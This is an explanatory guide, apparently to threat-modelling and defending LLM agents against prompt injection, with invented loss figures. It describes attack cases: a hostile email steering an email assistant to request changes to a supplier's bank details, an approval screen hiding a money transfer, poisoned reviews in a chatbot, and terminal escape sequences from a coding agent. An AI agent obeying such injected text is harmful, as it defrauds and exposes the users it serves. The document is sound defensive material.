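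A company whose staff rarely write to outsiders could remove outside email altogether. This company can't, so it asks the employee to approve outside emails. It requires approval only for this action because people who see many prompts stop reading them. It could cut the number of prompts further with what Brauchler calls dynamic capability shifting, in which software changes the available tools according to what the model has read. The assistant could then send a customer a message without approval if the message used only the employee's request, but would still need approval if it drew on a stranger's email.

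The approval screen must show what the software will actually do. In an example from Brauchler's slides, a person agrees to accept a friend request, but the tool call behind it transfers money. Ordinary code should therefore build the screen from the tool call itself, and the model should not influence how the screen describes the action. ETSI likewise requires technical measures to support human oversight wherever a company relies on that oversight to control a risk.

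A guardrail is the main defence in only one row, the reply on the employee's screen. No permission check can tell a true summary from a false one, so a detector that catches some false ones is worth having there. Insurance could transfer some of the remaining financial risk, but it wouldn't make a leaked contract confidential again.

### One row with a detector that always fails

Before the company adopted the rule for email to colleagues, its first design let the assistant write to any colleague from the employee's own account, with a detector screening incoming mail. Under Brauchler's assumption, the detector misses every hostile email. A criminal posing as a supplier could then have the assistant tell the accounts department, in the employee's name, to change the supplier's bank details, and nothing else in the design would stop the message.

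Under the revised design, the same failure lets the criminal put a false claim in a message to someone the employee has chosen. The message comes from an address that everyone knows belongs to the assistant, and it is labelled as including text from outside. The accounts department must also confirm new bank details by calling a number it already has. The false claim may still waste staff time, but it is much less likely to lead to a fraudulent payment.

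Invented figures illustrate how this affects the detector's value. Suppose 200 hostile emails a year reach the assistant, and 2 per cent of them, or four a year, would succeed without a detector. Each success costs $40,000 under the first design and $500 of staff time under the revised one.

| | Detector always fails | Detector stops half | Detector stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, loss per year | $160,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
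| Revised design, loss per year | $2,000 | $1,000 | $200 |

The company loses less with the revised design and a useless detector than with the first design and a good one. The revised design also makes its losses depend much less on the detection rate, which nobody knows well. If the vendor measured the 90 per cent rate on old attacks and the true rate is 50 per cent, the mistake costs $64,000 a year under the first design and $800 under the second.

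The same figures can also be a reason not to buy the detector. Under the revised design, it saves at most $1,800 a year in this row, which might not pay for the time people spend on false alarms. The company may still want the detector for the reply on the employee's screen, but it should base that decision on the row for that reply.

### A chatbot and a coding agent

The same method gives a very different result for a furniture shop's chatbot that answers from the shop's own product pages. Outsiders control only one source, the customer's message, and the only sink is that same customer's screen, so the shop has no dangerous pair to deal with.

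That changes if the chatbot starts to summarise customer reviews. Text from one customer can then reach another customer's screen, which Brauchler calls a persistent world. The dangerous combination is a hostile review in the input and a link in the output. The shop can deal with this by displaying links only to its own product pages. The main remaining risk is then false claims about sofas.

A coding agent is much harder to fit into a table. Its sources include web pages, bug reports and other people's code, and its main sink is a command line. A single command can read a file, send it somewhere and delete the original, so this sink includes nearly all the others. Removing the command line would make the agent much less useful, whereas the email assistant could do without running programs.

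It is useful to put the agent in a sandbox and draw a new table with the sandbox's exits as the sinks: the network addresses the agent can reach, the passwords it can use and the code it can submit. The company can then limit each exit. The text on the programmer's screen also needs care. The 2026 OWASP list warns about terminals that act on special character sequences in a model's output. These sequences can change what the terminal displays, so the software should remove them before a person reads the text and approves anything.

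Guardrails have a larger role here than in the email assistant. Deleting a folder may be what the programmer wants or a disaster, and the sandbox allows both. A classifier that compares each command with the request can catch some of the harmful deletions. The company can require tests and human review for code that leaves the sandbox, because unreviewed code is one of Shostack's examples of over-reliance on a model.

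### Testing the design

Each dangerous pair in the table suggests at least one test, and the right test depends on the control. To test a rule, testers can bypass the model and send a forbidden request directly to the tool. For example, they can try to change a record in the contract database and check that the database rejects the request. The result shouldn't vary, so one failure means there is a bug to fix. To test a guardrail, people or programs need to attack it repeatedly, adapting to it as they go, and measure how often the attacks succeed. To test human approval, testers can plant a wrong recipient in a few messages and count how many employees notice.

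Red Hat recommends keeping a fixed set of prompts and documents, with the expected decision for each, and rerunning it after any change to the model, the prompts, the document search or the rules. This catches old problems that return, but adaptive tests are still needed to find new ones. ETSI requires operators to test a system before deploying it and recommends independent testers.

Shostack suggests checking whether attack tests, bug reports and incidents reveal fewer or less severe problems over a longer period. A drop in the number of problems found indicates improvement only if the testers are still trying as hard as before.

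### Logging and response

ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do. For the email assistant, a useful record of each action would include the texts given to the model, the exact tool call, the result of each rule check and the name of anyone who approved the action. Without the list of texts, an investigator who finds a strange message can't tell which email caused it.

Rejected actions are probably the best warning sign. Legitimate requests should rarely lead the assistant to try to change a contract or submit an unapproved invoice, so a burst of rejections deserves attention. A detector's alerts, by contrast, may be mostly false alarms. Red Hat also recommends watching for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated probing of the same limit. David C adds that a company needs to know what normal use looks like before it can recognise anything suspicious.

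An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. The company should decide in advance who may switch the assistant off, how to cancel its credentials and how to find everyone who received a suspicious message. ETSI requires a tested incident plan and recommends being able to restore a known good state. For a system with memory, that includes deleting what the model saved after a certain date.

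Whether monitoring is a reasonable choice also depends on how quickly harm can occur. Monitoring suits the messages to colleagues, because the company can send a correction before much harm is done. It would be a poor choice for outside email, because a contract can be sent in a second and cannot be recalled.

### When not to deploy

ETSI requires a security assessment as part of deciding whether to create an AI system. A company that does the assessment after announcing a launch date will find it hard to decide not to create the system.

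A dangerous pair in the table is also a reason not to deploy if removing the capability would defeat the system's purpose, no rule can separate good uses from bad ones, no person can check each action, and the company couldn't accept the loss. Suppose a manager wants the assistant to read invoices from new suppliers and pay them overnight without review. The company can't remove the assistant's ability to pay new suppliers, because that is its purpose. A rule could cap each payment, but a criminal can send many small invoices. Nobody is available overnight to approve them, and a detector would have to rely on text the criminal wrote to tell whether an invoice is genuine. The company shouldn't deploy this version unless a cap on each night's total payments limits the possible loss to an amount it can accept.

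If the company rejects one version of the system, it can still consider others. The assistant could read the invoices overnight and prepare a list, and someone in finance could approve the payments in the morning after checking that the goods arrived. This would delay payment by a few hours, which doesn't matter for most invoices. If the company needs only the amount and the due date, it could ask suppliers to enter them in a web form. The form doesn't need a language model, so suppliers would have no model to target with prompt injection.
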